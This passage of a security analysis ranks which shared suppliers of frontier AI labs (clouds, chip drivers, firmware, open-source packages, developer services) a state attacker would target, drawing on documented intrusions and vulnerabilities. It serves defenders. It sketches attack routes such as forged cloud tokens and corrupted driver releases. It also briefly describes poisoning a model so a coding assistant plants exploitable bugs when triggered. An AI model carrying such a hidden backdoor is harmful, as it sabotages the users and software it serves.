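# How a state attacker would rank the suppliers that frontier AI labs share

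## What frontier AI labs share, and how a state would compare it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Most rent much of their computing, use other firms' chips, build their software partly from free code that outsiders maintain, and keep that software on hosted services that much of the technology industry also pays for. Competing labs therefore often depend on the same suppliers. A product or service that several labs rely on is a shared dependency, and one break-in at its supplier could reach all of them.

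Some of these markets are very concentrated. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and charted the ties among about 9,700 organisations. The part of their map that covers chips and computing holds 740 companies, but the ties bunch around a few of them, to the degree one would expect if about 18 equal companies held them all. (The figure counts reported relationships. By revenue, the authors think, the concentration would probably look higher.)

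Defenders cannot harden every supplier at once, so it helps to guess which one a capable state would attack first. The state's choice depends on what it wants, what it can already do and what it stands to lose.

### How a supplier becomes a way in

A lab gives a supplier access by installing its code or trusting its logins. Installed code runs with the permissions the lab has given it. A trusted login lets the supplier's systems, or people those systems authenticate, read and change things inside the lab. An attacker who takes over the supplier's build machines, signing keys or staff accounts gains this existing access. Little looks wrong from inside the lab, because the update carries the right signature and the login comes from the expected place.

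Attackers have used both routes against targets outside the frontier labs. In December 2022 attackers replaced a component of the test builds of PyTorch, a free toolkit for training AI models, with a malicious package that took data from the machines that installed it. Attackers also broke into the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning vendor. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and warn that even a company with perfect internal security may be vulnerable through the equipment and services it relies on.

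The attacker gets a foothold this way, meaning initial access. Getting from there to something valuable can be most of the work.

The suppliers that labs share fall into five classes:

- Cloud control planes: the cloud provider's own systems for identity, permissions and the creation and management of machines. An engineer who opens a cloud provider's web console to start a hundred servers and decide who may read a storage folder is using one.
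- Chip-vendor drivers: software that lets an operating system use a chip, usually with the system's highest permissions. NVIDIA's driver, without which a Linux server cannot make normal use of an NVIDIA processor, is the familiar case.
- Firmware suppliers: makers of the software stored inside hardware components, which runs before or beneath the operating system. The program on a server's motherboard that starts the machine is firmware.
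- Open-source packages: free code that programmers download and build into their own. PyTorch is one.
- Developer services: hosted tools for building software or running a lab's work, such as code hosting, automated builds, sign-in and chat. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, is an everyday example.

These are classes of product, and one company can appear in several. Microsoft runs a large cloud and also owns GitHub, and NVIDIA writes both drivers and firmware. The boundaries between classes are also chosen for convenience. The think tank RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides supply-chain attacks into three routes: services and equipment that an organisation uses, code that it builds into its own, and vendors who hold its information. That scheme puts a graphics processor and a chat program together under "services and equipment", although control of one gives an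 attacker something very different from control of the other.

### The attacker

The usual terms for describing attackers also come from RAND. It interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, then sorted hacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who runs such operations |
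|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security training | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
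| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The table classifies operations, not countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A state can therefore target AI labs at either level, and its choice of supplier may depend on the level. An ordinary team will probably not get permission to use the agency's best secret flaw, but a top-priority operation might.

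*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the OC5 operation as its main adversary. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. It adopts RAND's description of OC5 as about 1,000 people who work for years with up to $1 billion, on top of infrastructure and access that the state has developed over decades. For a study of suppliers, that existing access may matter more than the budget, because a state that gained access to a hardware maker long ago, for reasons unconnected with AI, may already have a way into labs that did not exist at the time.

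Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from its use inside the company, and rival states have strong reasons to acquire it or to stop someone else from having it. They list supply-chain compromise as one route of attack, alongside insiders, physical intrusion, network break-ins, intercepted signals that leak from equipment, and inputs designed to corrupt an AI system.

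RAND matched each capacity with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND is more cautious about an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. At least one lab, Google DeepMind, has set a much lower target for some risks. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it now commits to a "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. State operations at OC4 or OC5 are well beyond what that level is meant to stop.

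### What the attacker wants

A state could break into a lab with four different aims, and the best supplier for one may be a poor choice for another.

The most discussed attack is copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND explained the appeal by comparing costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are from 2024, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Frontier models' weights are hard to steal because they fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document.

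Stealing research differs in practice from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights work immediately, whereas a stolen method helps only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. It can then improve every model the thief trains until others discover the same thing or something better replaces it. Some methods are a few lines long and turn up in chat messages and design documents, away from the servers that hold the weights.

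*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sabotage. An attacker can make a model worse, for instance less capable or more expensive to run; ordinary performance tests should catch much of this. An attacker can also plant hidden behaviour that serves its own interests. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that introduces exploitable bugs only when it recognises American software, and rarely enough that they pass for normal errors. They think states are unlikely to invest heavily in making models worse at current levels of AI capability, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons. They also regard poisoned training data as the main way to carry out either kind of sabotage. This makes a ranking of suppliers somewhat less useful for sabotage, since an attacker who can plant text on the public internet may not need a supplier at all.

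The last aim is standing access for later use. The attacker keeps a foothold but takes nothing until a crisis comes or the lab has built something worth stealing. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. The gap between those numbers suggests that agencies collect far more access than they expect to use soon.

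### Reach, privilege, detection risk and burned capability

Four properties of a supplier do most of the work in a comparison.

Reach is the number of frontier labs that a compromise of the supplier could affect. It is an upper limit, because an attacker can often send the malicious code only to certain customers, which is called selective delivery. Attackers have a reason to do this, since more victims mean more people who might notice.

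Privilege is what a compromised component is allowed to read or change inside a lab. An attacker who controlled a chat service that every lab used could still see only what people typed into it. A driver on the machines that run the models is much closer to the model weights, even if fewer labs use it.

Detection risk is the chance that someone finds the attack before it has served its purpose. How long the attack must stay hidden depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a research document may need an afternoon, while one who wants the weights needs enough time to finish transferring a copy out of the lab. A planted behaviour has to go unnoticed through the rest of training and testing, and then for as long as the attacker wants to use it.

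Burned capability is what stops working once defenders discover the attack: a secret flaw, a stolen key, a cover identity, or the access itself. The most familiar kind is a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. RAND points out that states build such tools in advance and use them repeatedly, so one more attack costs them far less than the tool's full price. People often use that price, say $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser, to estimate how difficult an attack is. If defenders discover the attack, the state loses the tool's later uses. A flaw in a component that also runs in foreign ministries and power companies might be worth more to an intelligence agency than anything in an AI lab, and the agency might then choose not to use it against the lab.

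### A simple score

The four properties combine into a rough formula:

score = labs reached × chance that a foothold achieves the aim × chance of staying hidden long enough − value of what is burned

Privilege affects the second term because an attacker who controls a component that can read more is more likely to succeed. The unit is one success at one lab, so a burn value of 0.40 means the attacker would give up four-tenths of a success to keep the capability secret.

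A state might compare two hypothetical suppliers. Supplier A serves five labs, but its product has few permissions and an attack through it would probably be discovered early. Supplier B serves only two labs. Its product has wide permissions and few people inspect it, but an attack through it would use up something valuable to the attacker.

| Case | Labs | Chance of achieving the aim | Chance of staying hidden | Expected successes | Burned | Net score |
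|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Supplier B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Supplier B, dearer capability | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

With the first set of numbers, B's net score is 0.20 and A's is 0.10, even though B has less than half of A's reach. If the capability needed for B becomes more valuable, so that the loss from burning it is 0.55, B's net score falls to 0.05 and A ranks higher. The two tie when that loss is 0.50.

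The order flips in the third row because of something in the attacker's own stock of tools, which defenders mostly cannot see. The same two labs still use B, with the same permissions and monitoring. Defenders can count the labs that use a product, read its permissions, and roughly estimate how quickly they would catch an intruder, but they have to infer the burn value from how states have behaved.

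### What the score leaves out

Two of the simplifications are large enough to reverse the result. The formula adds successes as if a second lab's weights were worth as much as the first's, but a state that wants only one frontier model would care about the chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose discovery ends the attack at every lab, and the labs' outcomes are otherwise independent. For A the chance is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.12, which leaves 0.07 after the burn. For B it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45, which leaves 0.05, so A ranks ahead of B on the original numbers.

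Correcting the other simplification helps B. The formula subtracts the full burn every time, as if every attack were eventually discovered. If the attacker loses the capability only when discovery comes too early, the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 0.05 for A and 0.4 × 0.40 for B, and the scores become about 0.12 and 0.44. B would keep its lead even at the higher burn value. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on whether states expect their operations to stay secret permanently.

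This comparison leaves out politics. Banerjee and Aarne list attribution, diplomatic damage and retaliation as some of the things that hold states back, and these don't increase in simple proportion to the number of labs. An attack through a supplier used by businesses around the world could provoke a much stronger response than an attack on a single lab, even if the attacker stole the same file in both cases.

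The formula also scores each supplier separately, whereas real campaigns combine several methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress. Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, began with attacks on five vendors. A supplier with a poor score may be the easiest way into one with a good score. The formula leaves out preparation time and the option of ignoring shared suppliers and recruiting an employee instead. Its second term depends heavily on the lab, because a lab that keeps its weights on isolated machines lowers the chance that any foothold leads to them.

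The inputs are uncertain as well. RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. They agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and supply-chain attacks were among the categories they disagreed on most. Their answers don't support a precise probability for a state's attack through, say, a firmware supplier.

### No public ranking covers all five classes

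No public source ranks the five classes by reach, privilege, detection risk and burned capability together. The closest is the map by Cen and colleagues, which covers something like reach, and its top companies differ depending on the measure used. Google has the most links in total across the main kinds (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163) and Microsoft (1,031). The companies furthest upstream as providers are the chip manufacturer TSMC, the chip designer Groq and the computing provider Crusoe.

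That map's makers acknowledge that it omits private deals and that its coverage is densest around large model developers. It has two further limits for this purpose. Its unit is the organisation, so Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft's GitHub fall under one name. It also draws on news articles, press releases and company blogs, which will seldom mention a free package that a lab downloads without signing anything, however many labs run it. Such a package may well be in use at every lab. Nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, depends on third-party open-source packages, according to Brackett (2026) in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute.

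Expert participants in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged software supply-chain attacks feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs, and hardware supply-chain attacks much harder. But the harder rating applies to OC1 and OC2. Hardware attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence, which amateurs lack. An intelligence service may have all three, so the difference in ratings is little help in predicting the order in which a state would choose.

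The field has not settled what a ranking of shared AI suppliers would cover. Brackett asks the American government to agree on a definition of the AI supply chain before it does much else. She also notes that the United States has dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents, and has not replaced it.

The positions that follow are therefore reconstructed from official reviews of particular break-ins and from the work of threat-intelligence teams (groups, many at security companies, that track state hackers) and researchers who study one kind of component. Most of this work covers a single class without comparing it with the other four, and a firmware specialist is likely to notice the dangers of firmware first.

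## The case for cloud control planes

A state attacker might target a cloud provider first because of how logins work. When an engineer signs in, the provider's identity service checks the password and issues a token, a short digital statement of who the engineer is. The provider signs each token with a secret key. Mail, storage and the console that starts servers check the signature before letting the engineer in.

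An attacker who holds the signing key can issue tokens in anyone's name without guessing a password or breaking into the lab's network, and the same key may work on other customers. Control of the provider's management systems is about as useful, since those systems can create machines, copy disks and appoint administrators for every customer. A cloud provider may already hold what the attacker wants, whereas most suppliers offer only a foothold.

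### The provider's systems and the customer's account

All of this applies only to the provider's own control plane. Each customer also has an account on the cloud, which Microsoft calls a tenant, with its own administrators and keys. If an attacker steals one lab's administrator credentials or keys, the provider's systems keep working as designed and the attack reaches only that lab, however many others use the same cloud.

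Most incidents that the press calls cloud breaches are of this smaller kind, or come close to it. Cimpanu's *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (2026) reports the theft of passwords, tokens and keys from servers that the victims ran themselves. Some of those keys may well open cloud accounts, but the attacker had to collect them organisation by organisation. State groups work this way too. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a group that misused application credentials across many customers' Microsoft 365 environments. The group had compromised a shared supplier, ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other firms' computers, and the attack did not depend on control of Microsoft's cloud.

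Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which kind of intrusion they are looking at. When *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Paganini, 2026) covered an intrusion into the US Air Force's cloud platform in November, the attackers and the extent of the damage were still unknown. Such a case should not count as evidence for ranking cloud providers first.

### How many labs one provider reaches

Before 2025, OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic mainly on Amazon's and Google's. During 2025, each signed with the other's providers. That November, OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In October, Anthropic had announced access to as many as a million of Google's AI chips.

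The table lists the main arrangements that companies had announced or the press had reported by the end of 2025. CoreWeave rents out AI chips.

| Lab | Outside clouds | Own data centres |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | Stargate sites, which partners build and run |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Planned in Texas and New York |
| Google DeepMind | None of note | Google's |
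| Meta | CoreWeave, Google (press reports) | Many |
| xAI | Oracle | Colossus, in Memphis |

On this count, Google's infrastructure serves four of the five labs, including its own. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave each serve two. No provider serves all five, and Meta and xAI could probably keep their most valuable models off rented machines. Labs were adding providers quickly in 2025, so the counts could have risen since.

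A lab's contract with a cloud provider is only a loose guide to what an attacker would find there. The lab might use one cloud to train its next model and another only to serve an older model to customers. A lab can also depend on a provider without renting its chips, for instance by using Microsoft's identity service to sign employees in to their email.

### The stolen key of 2023

The best-documented attack on a provider was on Microsoft, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes it in detail. The attackers were a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the board describes as affiliated with the Chinese government. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Hotmail and Outlook accounts.

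The key still worked because Microsoft had put off retiring it, which it had planned to do in March 2021. Engineers were still replacing consumer keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them in 2021 after a large outage linked to that process. Microsoft's business mail service also did not properly check which of the company's two key systems had signed a token, so it accepted consumer tokens for company and government mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that with the key and this flaw, the group could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

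In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 read mail at only 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after the first known access. Microsoft had not noticed it. The department's security staff had three years' experience with suspicious mailbox activity and had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for a log that tracks access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal, but the staff investigated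 and called Microsoft the next day.

Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or infected a device. It took the company ten days to work out that the intruders, a group called Storm-0558, were signing tokens with one of Microsoft's own keys. After Microsoft disabled the key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens, and almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes.

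The Cyber Safety Review Board's account leaves open how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced a probable answer, that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of memory saved when a program fails. Soon afterwards it realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects, without direct evidence, a link to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought.

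The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also noted that a different state group had since got into Microsoft's corporate email, source code and internal systems. The American government attributes that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Storm-0558 seems to prefer targets that supply login systems. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to it with the group behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and with the 2011 breach of the security firm RSA, in which attackers stole secrets used to generate login codes. Those attackers had looked for the source code of login systems and for the engineers who worked on it. If the connection is right, people working for one state have targeted login suppliers for well over a decade,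 which is better evidence of a preference than any single break-in.

The group read only mail. The key could also have opened some other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft is confident the group did not use it on them. At an AI lab, the same attack would have exposed plans, research discussions and whatever employees attach to messages, but it would not by itself have given the attacker a copy of the model weights.

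### A fault that reached further

A flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025 comes closer to supporting the full argument. Dirk-jan Mollema, the security researcher who found it, describes it in *One Token to rule them all*. The flaw was in Entra ID, the service Microsoft's business customers use to sign in. Microsoft's own services used a special type of token to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which customer such a token belonged to. A token from Mollema's test account could therefore make him an administrator at any other customer, except probably those on the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

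An administrator in Entra ID can also take control of whatever the customer runs on Azure, Microsoft's service for renting servers and storage. Storm-0558's key gave access to mailboxes, but this flaw could have given an attacker access to servers and stored files as well. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Reading a customer's directory this way left no trace in that customer's logs. Changes usually left a record, but it would have looked as if a genuine administrator had made them. Mollema later published a way to tell the difference, based on mismatched names in the log entries. No customer could have known to look for this mismatch beforehand, and no security setting would have blocked the attack.

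Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. That makes large-scale abuse less likely, but an attacker who read only a few directories would have left much less to find. A state that had found the flaw first would have lost the use of it everywhere within days of someone else reporting it, because a provider can fix its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything.

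Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, pointed out that the flaw had survived the Secure Future Initiative, the security overhaul Microsoft began in November 2023. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote as a member of the board that he had seen significant effort at Microsoft to clear out old systems and improve basic security. But Mollema's flaw depended on an interface that Microsoft had already replaced and not yet switched off.

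### Provider-level incidents in 2026

No public case from 2026 matches Storm-0558. The nearest again involved Microsoft's identity business, but it gave the attackers much less. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that intruders used a flaw in a monitoring service to read customers' details, including administrators' email addresses. They got no passwords, tokens or working keys. The flaw had been live since 23 July, and Microsoft found it on 9 November. The company has not named the attackers or said how many customers they reached. A list of administrators helps an attacker target individual customers, but the attacker must still break into one account at a time.

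Acquia, a smaller web-hosting provider, may have fared worse. It had to restore its cloud management tools after an attack, and its customers had to replace their keys, according to DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026). Acquia is much smaller than the clouds that train frontier models, but its recovery shows how a break-in at a provider creates work for its customers.

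Serious flaws have also continued to appear in Entra ID. CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw from January with a severity score of 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026) describes one from May with a score of 10. Neither source lists known exploitation. In August, Microsoft (2026) disclosed another flaw with a score of 10, which could have let an outsider run code in the service. Microsoft initially marked it as exploited but corrected this a day later.

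These entries make Microsoft look worse than its competitors, and perhaps it is. But Microsoft now publishes flaws it has already fixed on its own servers, and says it does so for transparency. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that cloud providers do not always do this when customers don't need to install a fix. So a provider with a clean public record may have had few such flaws, or may not have announced them.

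### Would anyone notice?

Storm-0558 weakens a common argument that a state would not start here, which is that large clouds employ some of the best security teams in the world and watch their own systems constantly. A customer raised the alarm, and Microsoft lacked the logs to establish how or when it had lost the key. Clouds are not all alike, however. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other providers had defences that would have blocked or exposed the attack.

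Google rebuilt its identity system after Operation Aurora. Where possible, it now records each token it issues in a database and checks incoming tokens against those records, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon's system ties each signed request to one specific action, and Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys. These designs make a copied key much less useful. An attacker would need lasting control of the system that issues or checks logins, which is harder to get and harder to hide. However, the database check does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's login.

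Frequent key replacement helps in a similar way. The board suggested automatic monthly replacement as an example. At that pace, a key from 2016 would have been worthless long before 2023, and a state could not have held one in reserve until a lab finished an important model.

Customers' logs are another safeguard. American government investigators re-created the Storm-0558 attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log. But customers could detect the attack this way only if they had the log and read it. The board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and it recommended that providers supply such records free and keep them for at least six months. A frontier lab can afford the records and the analysts, so it should do better than the average victim of 2023. With a fault like the one Mollema found, however, the lab would have had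 no log entries to read until the attacker changed something.

### Can the provider read the weights?

A lab can also try to make the provider's access useless, most simply by encrypting stored weights with a key that the lab keeps outside the cloud. An attacker in the control plane can then copy the files but not use them. This protects the weights only while the model is idle, because a machine has to decrypt them to run it.

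Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and signs a statement of which software it has loaded. The lab checks that statement before sending the key that decrypts the weights. If everything works, someone who controls the cloud cannot read the weights, although they can still delete the machine.

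RAND recommended confidential computing for model weights in 2024, but public information doesn't show clearly how widely frontier labs use it for their largest models. It protects only part of what a state might want, because mail, code and research notes usually stay readable to the services that store them. It also moves trust from the cloud provider to the companies that make the processor and its firmware, so an attacker who can compromise those companies can get around it.

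### A rating on the four measures

Reach is high because a single provider serves two to four of the five labs, and labs that rent no machines from it may still use its identity service. Reach falls short of the top rating because three of the labs have large data centres, either their own or a parent company's, and because no known vulnerability has worked across several providers at once.

On an ordinary cloud, the provider's privilege is very high because its systems can read stored data and change who has access. If a lab uses confidential computing well, the privilege drops to moderate for its model weights but stays high for most other material. The very high rating is based partly on a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. A state has used a stolen provider key, but only to read email.

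Detection risk looks moderate and depends heavily on how much the attacker attempts. Storm-0558 lasted about a month before one unusually well-prepared victim noticed. Microsoft believes the group limited its own targets to lower the chance of discovery. An attacker who quietly read a lab's mail might go unnoticed for longer. Copying terabytes of weights, or planting an administrator who has to stay in place for months, gives both the lab and the provider more to notice.

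An agency would lose a great deal if its access to a cloud provider were discovered, so a provider resembles Supplier B in the earlier example. Storm-0558 used its key largely on people who dealt with China policy, and an agency might refuse to risk that kind of access for one lab. But if it were already using such a key on foreign ministries, the only added risk in targeting a lab would be that the lab's security team noticed first.

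## The case for chip drivers and firmware

Drivers and firmware already run on a lab's machines, while an attacker with a stolen cloud key has to get in from outside. To answer a question, a server has to hold the model's weights in readable form in its AI chips' memory, and the driver helps put them there. Some firmware keeps running even after an engineer shuts the server down.

Ordinary security tools run on the operating system and rely on it to see what the machine is doing, so code at that level or below can hide from them. A state that corrupted this code would be very close to the weights, in a place where few defenders look.

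### What a driver can touch

Researchers usually train models by writing Python code with a toolkit such as PyTorch. PyTorch calls the chip vendor's libraries for heavy arithmetic and for moving data between chips. For NVIDIA's chips, these libraries belong to a package called CUDA. The libraries pass the work to a part of the driver that has only the permissions of whoever started the program. That part calls the kernel driver for anything an ordinary program may not do, such as reserving memory on the chip. The chip also runs its own small programs, which the driver loads at startup.

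The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls what every other program may read. A kernel driver runs inside the kernel with the same permissions, so it can read or change any program's memory on that server, including passwords, encryption keys and model weights on their way to the chips. Labs usually run their software in containers, which keep programs apart, but containers don't prevent this because all the containers on a server share one kernel.

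Virtual machines are a stronger barrier. If a cloud provider splits a server between customers, a malicious driver in one customer's virtual machine normally cannot read another customer's data. But this does not protect a lab whose own driver is malicious, because the lab's weights are in the same virtual machine as the driver.

Confidential computing has the same gap, because the lab's own driver runs inside the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can refuse access even when the server's software is compromised. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Such hardware features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them by 2028 has to press its chip vendors now.

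### How many labs run NVIDIA's code

The research firm TechInsights estimated that NVIDIA had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) in 2023, as cited by Shah in the trade publication Dark Reading. The estimate leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, so it is not a good measure of NVIDIA's reach among frontier labs.

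The table gives a rough picture for late 2026, based on company announcements and press reports.

| Lab | Main AI chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | AMD; plans to buy Google TPUs |
| Anthropic | Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium | NVIDIA |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPUs | None of note |
| Meta | NVIDIA | AMD, its own chips, Google TPUs |
| xAI | NVIDIA | None of note |

NVIDIA's software therefore reaches four of the five labs, but it is the main platform at only three. *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts NVIDIA's share of Anthropic's computing at 10 per cent. It also reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called Anthropic an exception and credited it with all the growth in TPUs and Trainium, a view he has an obvious interest in promoting.

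Other labs have since moved towards Google's chips. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, over two days in October, OpenAI announced its plan to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first big cloud outside Google to offer them. The same week, Anthropic's filing to go public tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. If these plans go ahead, Google's chip software will also reach four of the five labs. AMD's reach is harder to judge. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, but that is a poor guide to how many are running today.

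Even a small share of a lab's computing can expose a whole model, because every group of machines that runs a model needs a complete copy of its weights. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it served its Claude models on NVIDIA chips, TPUs and Trainium. The tenth of its computing that runs on NVIDIA chips could hold a full copy of its best model, or only older ones. Anthropic's overall computing budget hints at what an intruder might find. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for research and development, where the unreleased models are.

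Using several kinds of chip protects a lab against sabotage or a sudden loss of supply. But it may make theft easier, because the lab then trusts several vendors' drivers and a thief needs to compromise only one. TPUs and Trainium don't add many new companies to trust. A state that wanted to corrupt their drivers would have to break into Google or Amazon, and once inside, it might find the cloud's control plane more useful.

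### Exploiting a flaw or corrupting a release

RAND wrote in 2024 that researchers were still reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers "at a high rate", and that no public programme paid people to find them. One of its examples, a flaw from January 2024, let a program read what another program had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including model weights. NVIDIA has kept publishing driver security bulletins several times a year since then, and they have regularly included flaws it rates as high severity.

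These flaws help an attacker who already has some access. For example, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the driver and the chips, and it does part of that work with full administrator rights outside the container. The security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) that let a malicious container take over the whole server. NVIDIA fixed it in July 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz considered it most dangerous on clouds where customers run their own containers on shared machines. The company had disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before.

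To use this flaw against a lab, a state would first have to get a malicious container onto one of the lab's servers. It would have to repeat this at each lab, and each lab could protect itself by updating. MITRE's record of the flaw includes a July 2025 US government assessment that found no exploitation.

Suppose instead that the state had broken into NVIDIA and changed the toolkit before release. NVIDIA would have signed the malicious version, and the labs would have installed it themselves. The state would not have needed prior access to any lab, and updating would not have helped until NVIDIA discovered the change. But this attack is much harder to prepare, because anyone who studies the toolkit may find a bug, whereas changing an official release requires access to NVIDIA's build systems and a way past its reviewers.

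A driver flaw would probably also stay useful for longer after discovery than a corrupted release. Wiz reported the flaw it found on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix on 15 July. Every customer then had to install the fix, which wasn't necessary with Microsoft's fix for Entra ID. A state can therefore keep using a driver flaw for a while against customers who are slow to update. If NVIDIA caught the state in its build system, the state would probably lose its access everywhere, and NVIDIA would probably search every recent release.

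### The small computer inside the server

A server has firmware in its disks, network cards, power supplies and chips. The firmware most useful to a remote attacker is probably in the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main circuit board. Technicians use this controller to restart a frozen machine, watch its screen or install software remotely. The controller works even when the server is shut down, according to the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023).

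*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the controller as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, storage and operating system. It starts before the server and stops only when someone cuts the mains power. Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disks does not change the controller. According to the NSA, America's signals-intelligence agency, attackers can use it to control a server "while bypassing traditional security tools".

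*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's own security researchers, reports 18 flaws in one widely used firmware package and working attacks for nine of them. From the controller, the researchers got into the server's operating system without a password. The firmware lacked several protections against memory attacks that are standard in modern software. The test server was an easy target in some ways, since its disk was unencrypted and it did not check the signatures on its startup software. But the researchers found that the controller could turn off that check on a server that used it.

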